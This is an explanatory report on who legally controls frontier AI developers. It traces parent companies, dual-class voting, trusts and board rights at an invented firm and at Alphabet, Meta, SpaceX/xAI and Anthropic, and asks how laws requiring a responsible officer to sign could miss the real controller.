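# Who Controls a Frontier AI Developer: Parent Companies, Trusts, Boards and Special Voting Rights, and Laws That Require a Responsible Person to Sign

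## How a company's decisions are controlled, and why a signature can miss the controller

A frontier developer is the legal entity that trains a frontier AI model, one of the most capable models of its day, and AI laws place their duties on that entity. The people who decide what it does may instead be at a parent company, trust or nonprofit, or they may be founders with special shares or parties that supply money or computing power under contract. Company law settles most questions about who holds that power. For American developers this is usually the law of Delaware, where most large US companies have incorporated, as Anthropic noted in a 2023 description of its own governance. In this report, "covered decisions" are decisions to start or continue a large training run, to use a frontier model inside the company, to release it, or to halt any of these.

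In an invented example, Tarn Models trains a frontier model. Tarn Holdings owns all of its shares, and a founder named Marsh holds 60% of the votes in Tarn Holdings. A law requires a senior officer of the developer to sign a statement that the company has tested the model and found its risks acceptable. Marsh wants to beat a competitor and tells the subsidiary's chief executive that the model will ship on the first of the month. Iyer, the technology chief, signs the statement three days before that date. Some weeks later, a user does serious damage with the model, and the regulator finds only Iyer's name in the file.

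Iyer may have believed every word, but could have held the model back only until another technology chief was appointed. Marsh, who signed nothing and has no post at Tarn Models, could have held it back indefinitely. A lawmaker who wants the signature to affect the release therefore needs to find out who decides and make that person answerable.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

A company's shareholders (Delaware's statutes call them stockholders) own its shares and elect its directors, who sit on a board and oversee the business. The board chooses the officers, such as the chief executive and the chief technology officer, and the officers hire and direct everyone else. A company that controls another through its shares is a parent, and the company it controls is a subsidiary. Most statutes call two entities affiliates if one controls the other or if both have the same controller.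 The ultimate parent is the person or entity at the top of the chain, whom nobody else controls.

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. According to the law textbook on Open Casebook, shareholders have no right to run the business day to day. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of Delaware's Court of Chancery repeated the settled view that directors manage the company even when one shareholder controls it.

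So Marsh's instruction binds nobody under company law, and the directors of Tarn Models could lawfully ignore it. They probably won't, because Marsh could have them replaced. Marsh's votes elect the board of Tarn Holdings, which may vote its shares in Tarn Models like any other owner under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*. The holders of a majority of votes can ordinarily remove directors with or without cause. Because Tarn Holdings is the only shareholder of Tarn Models, it can elect their replacements by written consent, without a meeting. The new directors then choose new officers, and nobody has to issue an order about the model.

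This chain of control can be slow, though. If Tarn Holdings has a staggered board that elects a third of its directors each year, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Marsh would then need two annual elections to replace most of the board. Anthropic's trust also acts indirectly. It elects and removes directors, but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the company's prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

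### Five ways to control a covered decision

A controller is anyone who can decide who runs a company or what it does. A person can get that power in five main ways and may use several at once.

**Votes.** By default, each share carries one vote and the board candidates with the most votes win, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. A company's charter can change the number of votes per share, and the Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* permits share classes with full, limited or no voting powers. If Marsh owns 13% of Tarn Holdings in shares that carry ten votes each, and every other share carries one, Marsh has about 60% of the votes. Marsh would then win every contested board election while collecting only 13% of any dividend.

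Voting power can be separated even further from economic ownership. In Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single Class F share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the Class A shares, the class sold to the public, will together carry 49.9%. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the Class F share, which has no economic rights. The founders' economic stake is in Class A. According to figures in a second Financial Express article, each founder will own about 3.2% of that class after the offering, or about 22% for all seven. Business partners are in the opposite position, as NDTV Profit describes a Class N, meant mainly for them, with no general voting rights.

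**Appointment rights.** A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. An investor with 5% of Tarn Holdings might hold a class that elects four of its seven directors. Marsh, with 60%, would then choose the other three, and could not remove the investor's four without cause, because the Delaware Code reserves that vote for the class that elected them. Anthropic's trust has this kind of right over a majority of the company's board.

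**Protective provisions** are clauses that forbid the company to take listed steps without a named holder's consent. For example, an early investor in Tarn Holdings might have a clause that bars every company in the group from spending more than $1 billion on one training run without the investor's written consent. The investor could block such a run but could not order one. How much control the holder gets depends on which steps are listed. If the list included suspending a main product, the investor could stop the company from doing so.

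In the *Moelis* case, an investment bank's founder, Ken Moelis, had an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen categories of action, although he held less than a majority of the votes. The company argued that a veto leaves the board free to decide. Laster disagreed, quoting a legal scholar's line that "the power to review is the power to decide". He struck down the consent requirements because, taken together, they let the board manage only with Moelis's permission, and because most of them should have been in the company's charter rather than a private contract.

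Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the agreement had taken too much power from the board, as Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains. By then the legislature had changed the statute to let a company promise its shareholders by contract that it will not act without their consent, provided the terms do not conflict with the charter and would have been lawful in it. Laster's account of the power a veto gives still seems right, but the veto may now be in a contract, so a reader who checks only the charter can miss it.

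**Contracts for money or computing power.** A lender or supplier can have power over a company's decisions without owning shares. For example, a cloud company might rent chips to Tarn Models on terms that let it cut off service if Tarn releases a model through a rival's cloud. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for its listing disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. A sum that large indicates dependence on suppliers, which is weaker than control. Whether any of the suppliers could delay a release depends on the suspension and termination clauses in their contracts.

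Lenders can also gain votes by financing a company. MPower Financing, a student-loan company, was short of cash in early 2025 and close to breaching the terms of its debt. According to Greco and Guarnera (2026), *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, a committee of its directors accepted financing from two existing lenders, which let the lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%.

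**Holding an executive post.** Marsh could become chief executive of Tarn Models, and the instruction to ship would then be an ordinary order to staff. The board can remove a chief executive, so this power is only as secure as the holder's influence over the board. A law that requires the chief executive to sign would then apply to Marsh, but one that lets the company pick any senior officer still might not.

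Delaware law recognises that a person can control a company through a combination of votes and a management position. The Delaware Code's conflict-of-interest rules define a controlling stockholder as anyone who has a majority of the votes, the right to put a majority on the board, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority, where those last two together amount to majority control in practice. The definition applies only to those rules, so an AI statute would have to adopt it expressly. It does not cover a supplier with no shares and no right to choose directors.

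### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Directors owe the company and its shareholders two such duties, loyalty and care, which the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. Under the duty of care, they must make informed decisions, though courts intervene only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that a majority of unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

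The duty of loyalty also forbids directors to break the law for profit. If an AI statute prohibited the release, the directors of Tarn Models could not properly go along with Marsh. But if the statute only requires a signed statement, they have complied once Iyer signs. Outsiders can do little to enforce the directors' duties, because the right to sue directors belongs to shareholders and the only shareholder of Tarn Models is Tarn Holdings. Marsh also faces little risk of liability. Under the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder owes damages for breach of fiduciary duty only for disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit, and not for carelessness about a model's risks.

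A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. This form protects a cautious board. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing*, a lawsuit over MPower's financing, that PBC directors, unlike the directors of an ordinary corporation, need not seek the highest price for shareholders when they sell control. It was the first written Delaware decision on the duties of PBC directors. A PBC board that delays a profitable model can cite the same duty to balance interests.

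The law limits who can sue to make the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) be cautious. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the public benefit does not give directors a duty to the people it is meant to serve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported for Anthropic, listing would lower the threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. If the PBC is a wholly owned subsidiary, only the parent can sue.

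Even a shareholder who can sue may lose, because the statute treats a director's duty as met if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court dismissed the claims in *Drakes Landing* on this ground. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the plaintiffs mainly attacked the search for a better offer and did not challenge the balancing as a whole, so nobody has yet tested a claim that a board neglected the public. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue, and called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate". The PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless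 its charter or bylaws require it.

Some developers add a trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can complain to a court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead and has no such people. Anthropic set up a purpose trust whose purpose matches the company's own.

### What a signature rule does

A signature rule legally requires a specified person to sign a statement about a company's conduct and be accountable for its truth. There are two forms of signature rule, which people tend to conflate in public debate.

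In the personal form, a person signs and faces the consequences if the statement is false. Iyer's statement was of this kind. In the corporate form, someone signs a code of practice or an accord as the company's agent, and the promise is the company's. If Tarn Models signs a code, Tarn Holdings has promised nothing. If the company breaks the code and is fined, shareholders bear the cost in proportion to the value they own. Marsh, who made the whole decision but owns 13% of the value, would bear about $13 million of a $100 million fine.

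Requiring a named person to sign can move responsibility down the company, even though the the requirement was meant to move it up. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on statements from the company's officers, so once Iyer has signed, the board has a document to rely on if a shareholder later sues. The company may also reimburse an officer's legal costs, judgments and fines if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests, and it may buy insurance for the rest.

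Iyer's signature is still useful because Iyer knows the test results and Marsh may not, and a founder's signature is weak evidence for a technical claim the founder cannot judge. An officer's refusal to sign also causes delay and leaves a record. But at Tarn, different people are responsible for whether the tests were done properly and for the decision to release the model.

### The order of work

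To find who controls a developer, an analyst starts with the exact legal name of the entity that trains the model. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, gives "Anthropic, PBC", of Delaware. The analyst traces who holds the votes in that entity, then who controls each holder, until reaching one that nobody controls. The analyst then reads the charter and shareholder agreements for special rights, and next looks for vetoes held outside the ownership chain by lenders, computing suppliers and governments.

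The result describes control only on paper, so it needs to be tested against past disputes. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff, and TIME reported that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. Drafting comes last, because the text has to name a power and the earlier work identifies which one. A drafter who starts with the wording will probably write "a senior officer of the developer", which at Tarn Models means Iyer.

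## Tracing ownership and counting votes up to the ultimate parent

An analyst traces a developer's owners from the bottom up, in five steps:

1. Find the exact legal name of the entity that trains the model.
2. List who holds its shares, class by class.
3. Work out how many votes each holder can cast and how many directors each can elect.
4. If one holder has control, do the same count for that holder.
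5. Stop at a holder that nobody controls, which is the ultimate parent.

In the hypothetical case of Tarn Models, the trace goes up to Tarn Holdings and then to Marsh, where it ends because Marsh is an individual and has no shareholders.

Even finding the developer's legal name can take some work, because companies release models under brand names that may cover several entities. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock-market listing, defines "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC together with its subsidiaries. This definition doesn't specify which subsidiary trains the Grok models. A model's terms of service, or a filing under an AI law, may give a more exact name.

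### Where to find the facts

| Document | Useful contents | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Share classes, votes per share, which class elects which directors | Who holds the shares; private agreements between holders |
| Proxy statement, which a listed US company sends shareholders before its annual meeting | Shares and votes of directors, senior officers and holders above 5% | Smaller holders |
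| Prospectus, which a company publishes when it sells shares to the public | The same holdings before and after the sale, and the risks of having a controlling holder | Anything that changes after its date |
| UK register of persons with significant control | Anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or the right to appoint most directors | Exact percentages; the people behind a listed parent |

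The proxy statement is usually the best place to start for a listed American company, but the reader may still have to work out how a holder's share of the votes differs from their share of the company's value. The House Committee on Financial Services (2018) approved a bill that would have made companies with several share classes publish both percentages for each director, executive officer and holder above 5%.

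A private American company can disclose much less. Anyone can order its charter from the state of incorporation, which might show that one class of shares carries ten votes each, but not who owns them. The company need not publish its list of shareholders or the agreements among them. Until it lists its shares or a listed company buys it, an analyst often has to rely on press reports and court filings.

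### Counting votes through share classes and chains of companies

Marsh holds 13% of the shares in Tarn Holdings but 60% of the votes, because Marsh's shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one. If there are 100 shares, Marsh casts 130 of the 217 votes with its 13 shares.

In general, an owner with a fraction *s* of the shares, at *k* votes each against one vote for everyone else's, has this fraction of the votes:

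*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

The owner reaches half the votes when *s* equals 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, that is one share in eleven, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes, it is one share in twenty-one. A lawyer once described to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, a company that had 1,000 shares with one vote each and 50 with twenty votes each. The 50 shares were under 5% of the total but carried half of the 2,000 votes.

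A chain of companies, often called a pyramid, can also let a person control a company while owning less than half of its value. If a person owns 51% of a parent, and the parent owns 51% of a subsidiary, the person controls both, because whoever controls the parent decides how it votes its whole holding. The person's share of the subsidiary's value is only 51% of 51%, or about 26%, because other people own part of each company. If the subsidiary owned 51% of a third company, the person would control that company too, with about 13% of its value.

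FTC staff applied this logic in 2024, when a lawyer asked about a Holdings Corp that wholly owned three companies, which held 49%, 39% and 12% of an operating company. Although none of the three held half, the FTC (2024) confirmed that Holdings Corp held 100% and controlled the operating company. A Treasury rule on investment abroad, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled foreign entity*, also counts all of a subsidiary's votes as its parent's.

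An analyst who multiplies votes down the chain will therefore miss the controller. If Tarn Holdings owned only 51% of Tarn Models, multiplying Marsh's 60% by 51% would give 31%, and Tarn Models would appear to have no controller. But Marsh would control it while holding 6.6% of its value (13% of 51%).

### The merger-notification test of control

American merger law has a test for where to stop tracing ownership. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, and the rules have to identify who is on each side of the deal. The federal regulation *16 C.F.R. Part 801* defines an ultimate parent as an entity that no other entity controls, and a human being counts as an entity. A holder controls a corporation if it has 50% or more of the voting securities or a contractual right to name 50% or more of the directors, so two holders with 50% each are both ultimate parents.

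The ultimate parent must file the notification or authorise another entity in its group to file it, and the Code of Federal Regulations lets an ultimate parent who is an individual use a legal representative. The rules add together the holdings of spouses and their minor children, and count shares in a revocable trust as belonging to the person who set it up. An irrevocable trust normally holds its own shares. A later FTC amendment, *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, treats anyone with the contractual power to name half of the trust's trustees as controlling it.

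When a company's share classes elect different directors, a plain count of votes can mislead. Under section 801.12 of the rules, the analyst multiplies the holder's fraction of the votes in each class by the fraction of the board that class elects, then adds the results for all classes.

The rules give an example with ten directors. Class A has 1,000 votes and elects four directors, while Class B has 100 votes and elects six. A holder with 500 Class A votes and 60 Class B votes has 20% (500/1,000 × 4/10) plus 36% (60/100 × 6/10), or 56% in total, and therefore has control.

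The weighting changed the answer in a case a lawyer put to the FTC (2013). An investment vehicle owned all of a company's Class 1 shares, which were about 46% of the common stock and elected five of the nine directors. The lawyer thought the company was its own ultimate parent because nobody held half of the shares. FTC staff multiplied the vehicle's 100% holding of Class 1 by the 5/9 of the board which that class elected and got 55.56%, so the vehicle controlled the company. Staff advice does not bind the Commission, but here it follows directly from the text of the rule.

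The formula can also miss a controller. In the company with ten directors, a holder with 60 Class B votes and no Class A votes would win every Class B election and choose six directors, but would score only 36%. The contractual part of the test may not identify this holder either, because the FTC (2022) told another lawyer to analyse rights attached to shares separately from rights granted by contract. The analyst should calculate the weighted score and also check which directors each holder can elect alone.

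Under the test, control of an unincorporated entity, such as a limited liability company (LLC), depends on a right to half of its profits, or to half of its assets if it dissolves, regardless of votes. The rules do not count a foreign government as an entity, so they treat two companies controlled by the same state as separate.

The rules on foreign investment in American companies use a broader test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", and includes power that comes from a "dominant minority" of the votes. An older numbering of the same definition, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 800.204 Control*, lists other sources of control, including special shares, contracts and informal arrangements to act together. Under this test, the holder of 60 Class B votes would have control. The test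 also leaves more to judgment, so lawyers could disagree about who meets it. The merger test usually gives one answer, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with another Google research group in 2023. The resulting research unit, Google DeepMind, has staff in several countries, and its name does not show which legal entity trains a given Gemini model. Identifying that entity is necessary for applying a signature rule, which covers the entity and its officers, but matters less for finding the ultimate parent, because Alphabet owns both Google and DeepMind. The UK register may not show who controls Alphabet, because British rules let a subsidiary's entry stop at a parent listed on a major American exchange.

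Alphabet has three share classes. Class A carries one vote a share, Class B carries ten, and Class C has no votes except where the law requires them. Class A has 41.17% of the votes and Class B has 58.83%, according to a June 2026 prospectus supplement on the website of Stifel (2026), an investment bank. At ten votes a share, Class B's majority comes from only about one-eighth of the voting shares, or about 7% of all Alphabet shares.

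Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares and together had about 52.7% of the votes in 2026. They kept voting control after they stepped down from leading the company, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Both remain directors, and the Alphabet (2026) proxy statement lists them as nominees for re-election, along with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

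Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, works for Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Page and Brin can elect that board if they agree, because the company's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require directors to win a majority of the votes present. DeepMind's leaders once sought more independence from Google, but they remain under this chain of control.

Under the merger test, Alphabet is its own ultimate parent unless a contract gives Page or Brin more power. Classes A and B vote together for the same directors, and the FTC (2014) treats classes that vote together as a single class, so the weighting of votes does not change the result. Page and Brin hold roughly equal numbers of votes, and neither has half. The rules combine the holdings of spouses but not those of co-founders. A law that borrowed this test would therefore cover Alphabet but not the two people who can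 replace its whole board when they agree. If they disagreed, neither could elect a director without other shareholders' support.

Class B shares carry ten votes each, but they turn into Class A shares, which carry one, when their owner sells them. When a Class B holder other than the founders, Page and Brin, sells, the total number of votes falls, so the founders' percentage of the votes rises without their buying anything.

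### Meta

Meta Platforms develops its AI models in-house, so there is little ownership chain to trace. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to an April 2026 shareholder filing on the website of ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the Class B shares and about 61% of the votes. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his stake at roughly 13% of the shares, so his position is almost the same as Marsh's in the earlier calculation.

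An outsider can check the 61% from the results of Meta's annual meeting. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares were present or voted by proxy on 27 May 2026. At ten votes per Class B share, that is about 5.18 billion votes. Meta gave this as 92.19% of all possible votes, so the total was about 5.62 billion. *Meta AGM Results*, from the shareholder newsletter corpgov, took Zuckerberg's holding from the proxy statement as 3,418,879,127 "shares". This must be a count of votes, because Meta has far fewer shares. It is 60.8% of all possible votes and, because some other shareholders did not vote, 66% of those present.

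At the same meeting, a proposal on Meta's dual-class structure failed, with 26.5% of the votes cast in favour. If Zuckerberg voted all of his shares against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes supported it.

Zuckerberg's votes alone meet the merger test for control, so Meta's ultimate parent is a person, who is also its chairman and chief executive. A rule requiring the chief executive to sign would therefore apply to the person who controls Meta. At Alphabet, the same rule would apply to Pichai, who does not control the company.

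### SpaceX and xAI

xAI has changed its legal form and its corporate parent several times since Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023. It began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed it had given up that status by May 2024. The change removed the directors' legal duty to consider the public benefit, but it did not in itself move any votes, and Musk remained the controller.

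On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X Holdings, which owned the social network X. The top company in the ownership chain was then X.AI Holdings Corp., with Musk above it. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings, now an LLC, and became the top company, with Musk still above it. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives the same order of mergers.

As a private company, xAI did not have to publish a table of its owners, so the best evidence of who controlled it comes from the prospectus of its buyer, SpaceX. SpaceX restated its past accounts there to include xAI and X because both mergers were "between entities under common control". This accounting judgment does not show Musk's exact votes in xAI, but it does mean that the same party controlled both sides of each deal. In an FTC example of how the merger rules work, a human being who controls two separate corporations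 forms a single "person" with both. xAI's top company changed twice in eleven months, so a law that traced ownership only that far would have covered a different company each time, while a law that traced it to the ultimate parent would have covered Musk throughout.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Texas law governs its internal affairs. Each Class A share, the kind it sold to the public in June 2026, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Before the sale, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). According to the prospectus, this would fall to 82.4% after the sale, or to 82.3% if the banks managing it bought all the extra shares they had an option to buy.

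Musk's control depends on more than his share of the votes, because Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board by themselves. He controls those seats as long as he holds more than half of the Class B votes. All shareholders elect the remaining directors together, and he controls those seats as long as he has more than half of the combined votes. For example, if the board had nine seats, Class B filled five of them, and Musk still held 93.6% of Class B, his share under the merger formula would be 93.6% × 5/9 plus 82.4% × 4/9, or about 89%.

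SpaceX's Class B holders could keep the right to elect most of the board after losing their majority of the votes. If Class B shrank to five of every 100 shares, it would carry 50 of 145 votes, or about 34%, but it would still elect most of the board unless the charter ended that right at some threshold. A person with three of those five shares could then choose a majority of the directors with 3% of the company's stock.

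Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. The directors therefore lack a board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive, and a group of investors complained in a letter that Musk would have to vote against himself to be fired.

The same article contains a common mistake, confusing share ownership with voting power. It cites investors' estimate, made before the company published its filing, that Musk would have 79% control with 42% of the equity, but then attributes SpaceX's status as a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules to his owning more than half of the shares. That status depends on votes for directors, and the prospectus bases it on Musk's voting power. A reader who looked only at the 42% might conclude that the other shareholders could outvote him.

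### Agreements to vote together and weighted votes on the board

Holders who look separate in an ownership table may have agreed to vote as a block. Suppose three founders each have 20% of a company's votes and sign a contract to vote all their shares as any two of them decide. The table would show no holder near a majority, but any two founders, with 40% of the votes, could direct all 60% and elect the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders will combine their votes more openly, through a company that holds their special share.

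In a listed American company, shareholders who agree to act together must report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, if they own more than 5% of a voting class between them. The analyst should check those reports as well as the proxy statement. In a private company, a voting agreement may be known only to the people who signed it. The merger test does not automatically combine the votes of founders who have such an agreement, but the foreign-investment test expressly covers arrangements to act together.

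Control can also come from directors' votes on the board. Directors normally have one vote each, but Delaware law lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others. Press reports in 2025 said that Mira Murati, who leads the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, had a board vote that outweighed those of all the other directors combined. On a board of five, for example, a director with five votes could outvote the other four if they had one vote each.

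A director with this power can settle a covered decision at a single board meeting, while a shareholder like Marsh may first have to replace the directors. The merger test would probably not capture this power, because its formula counts the seats a holder can fill, not the votes each director casts. A shareholder with the right to fill only that one seat of five would score 20%. Unlike a shareholder, the director owes the company duties of loyalty and care whenever she votes. She also keeps the power only while nobody can remove her from the board or change the charter.

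The reports about Murati's vote are more than a year old, and Thinking Machines Lab is a private company, so they do not show that the arrangement is still in place. Delaware requires such a clause to be in the charter, so if the company is incorporated there, a current copy of its charter from the state would show whether the clause is still in force.

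## Reading a trust's powers: Anthropic

Counting votes works as long as each holder in the chain has owners of its own. A trust has none, so an analyst who reaches one has to read its terms and ask:

1. Whom can the trust appoint and remove? The right to elect four of seven directors is worth far more than the right to elect three.
2. Who chooses the trustees? If Marsh moved the Tarn shares into a trust but kept the right to replace its trustees, Marsh would still control the company.
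3. What must the company tell the trustees, and how early? They can't act on a release they hear about afterwards.
4. Who pays the trustees and their advisers?
5. Who can change or end the trust? If the people it restrains can do so easily, its other powers are worth little.
6. Who can go to court if the trustees neglect its purpose? A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain.

Anthropic and its lawyers have described the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in enough detail to answer most of these questions. Some of the answers changed between the trust's creation in 2023 and the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, so older sources may be out of date.

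### The 2023 design

Anthropic's founders planned early for an outside body. The documents for a 2021 funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. Before that happened, Anthropic turned the committee into a trust and created a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains how the shares worked. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote it, were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, so they knew its terms well but were hardly neutral about its merits. The board had five seats at the time. The trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three, with each step following a set date or a fundraising milestone. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. It also created a separate seat for investors who joined in the 2023 funding round or later.

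Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office choose their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first, but nobody outside the trust can impose a trustee on it. Under the merger rules, a contractual power to name half of the trustees would count as control. Nobody has that power, so a chain of control that reaches this trust ends there.

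The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also get advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, though it is unclear whether releasing a new model would count. Anthropic calls these notice rights "protective provisions", a term that usually means a right to refuse consent. Here, the trustees can object or try to change the directors, but they have no veto.

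The Class T shares had only a very small claim on Anthropic's profits, which keeps the trustees from gaining much when the company grows. It also leaves the trust with little income of its own, so the trust depends on Anthropic for staff and advice. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues stated what the trustees are paid or who sets their fees. If Anthropic can cut those fees, it has some power over the trustees.

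The designers provided three ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would then be negotiating with their own appointees. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experiment, and it arranged for the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power.

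The company can enforce the trust's terms in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but members of the public cannot. The people who can sue therefore mostly have money in the company. They might well sue trustees who went too far in the name of safety, but they have less reason to sue trustees who did too little.

### The argument that the trust might be powerless

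Anthropic's 2023 description gave no percentages for the shareholder supermajority, and in 2024 critics argued that the trust might be powerless. If the threshold was low, or if a few holders friendly to management had most of the votes, shareholders could take away the trust's powers as soon as it used them. Trustees who knew this might never use those powers. One critic then ordered the company's charter from the State of Delaware.

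The charter weakened the argument. The supermajority was reportedly as high as 85%, so holders of little more than 15% of the votes could keep the trust in place. Changing the trust's rights in the charter apparently also required approval from 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken it. The trustees could have replaced those directors before the vote if they had found out in time.

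The charter also set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Late in 2023, when the trust still elected only one of five directors, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* put the money raised at $7 billion, though some of it may have been promised rather than paid. Because the eight months ran from the board's determination, the existing directors had some influence over when the trust would gain its majority.

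Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees, and critics worried that it might give shareholders an easier way than the charter did to remove the trust's powers. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all use the same amendment procedures. If so, the trust agreement provides no easier way, but an outsider would need its text to check. The shareholders' right to enforce the trust seems less threatening, since Delaware's law on purpose trusts allows it and the right probably matters only when trustees break the trust's terms.

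The charter also did not show who owned the shares, so nobody outside the company could tell how close the founders and largest investors came to holding 85% together. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter defend investors' power to end the trust, but the strength of that power depends on how large their combined holding is.

The trust had powers on paper, so "powerless" was too strong. Critics had better evidence that it was slow to use them. Two of the first five trustees had left by April 2024, and months later the trust had not replaced either of them or filled a vacant board seat.

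### Five share classes at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to the news site Libnanews, which also described the final prospectus. The company now has five classes of shares. NDTV Profit set out their main rights, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, added details about who holds Classes E and N.

| Class | Holders | Votes on general matters | Other rights | Share in profits |
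|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires them | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an outsider | Yes |
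| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally none | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

General matters include the election of every director except the Class T directors. The Class T holding is now a single share, which the trustees vote as a unit and cannot sell.

A deal lawyer who compared seven drafts of the filing, in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), found that the first draft left control with the trust and had no Class F, the founders' share. A later amendment added Class F.

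For each shareholder vote, the charter gives the single Class F share however many votes make up 50.1% of the total, or about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote. A founder's stake of about 240 million shares is 3.2% of Class A, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the Class F share carries roughly 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about 1.004 billion votes and keep 50.1% of the total. At Meta or SpaceX, by contrast, each new ordinary share slightly reduces the founder's percentage of the votes.

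### The seventh director

The trust elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own, though it is often said to elect four. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. La Nación expects the founders to control the committee.

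Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to handle nominations. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", and KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on its nominating committee. KSL attributed the exemption to the trust's power over the board, while a Legal 500 article attributed it to the Class F share. If KSL is right, the trust's power is the legal reason a founder can sit on the committee that limits that power.

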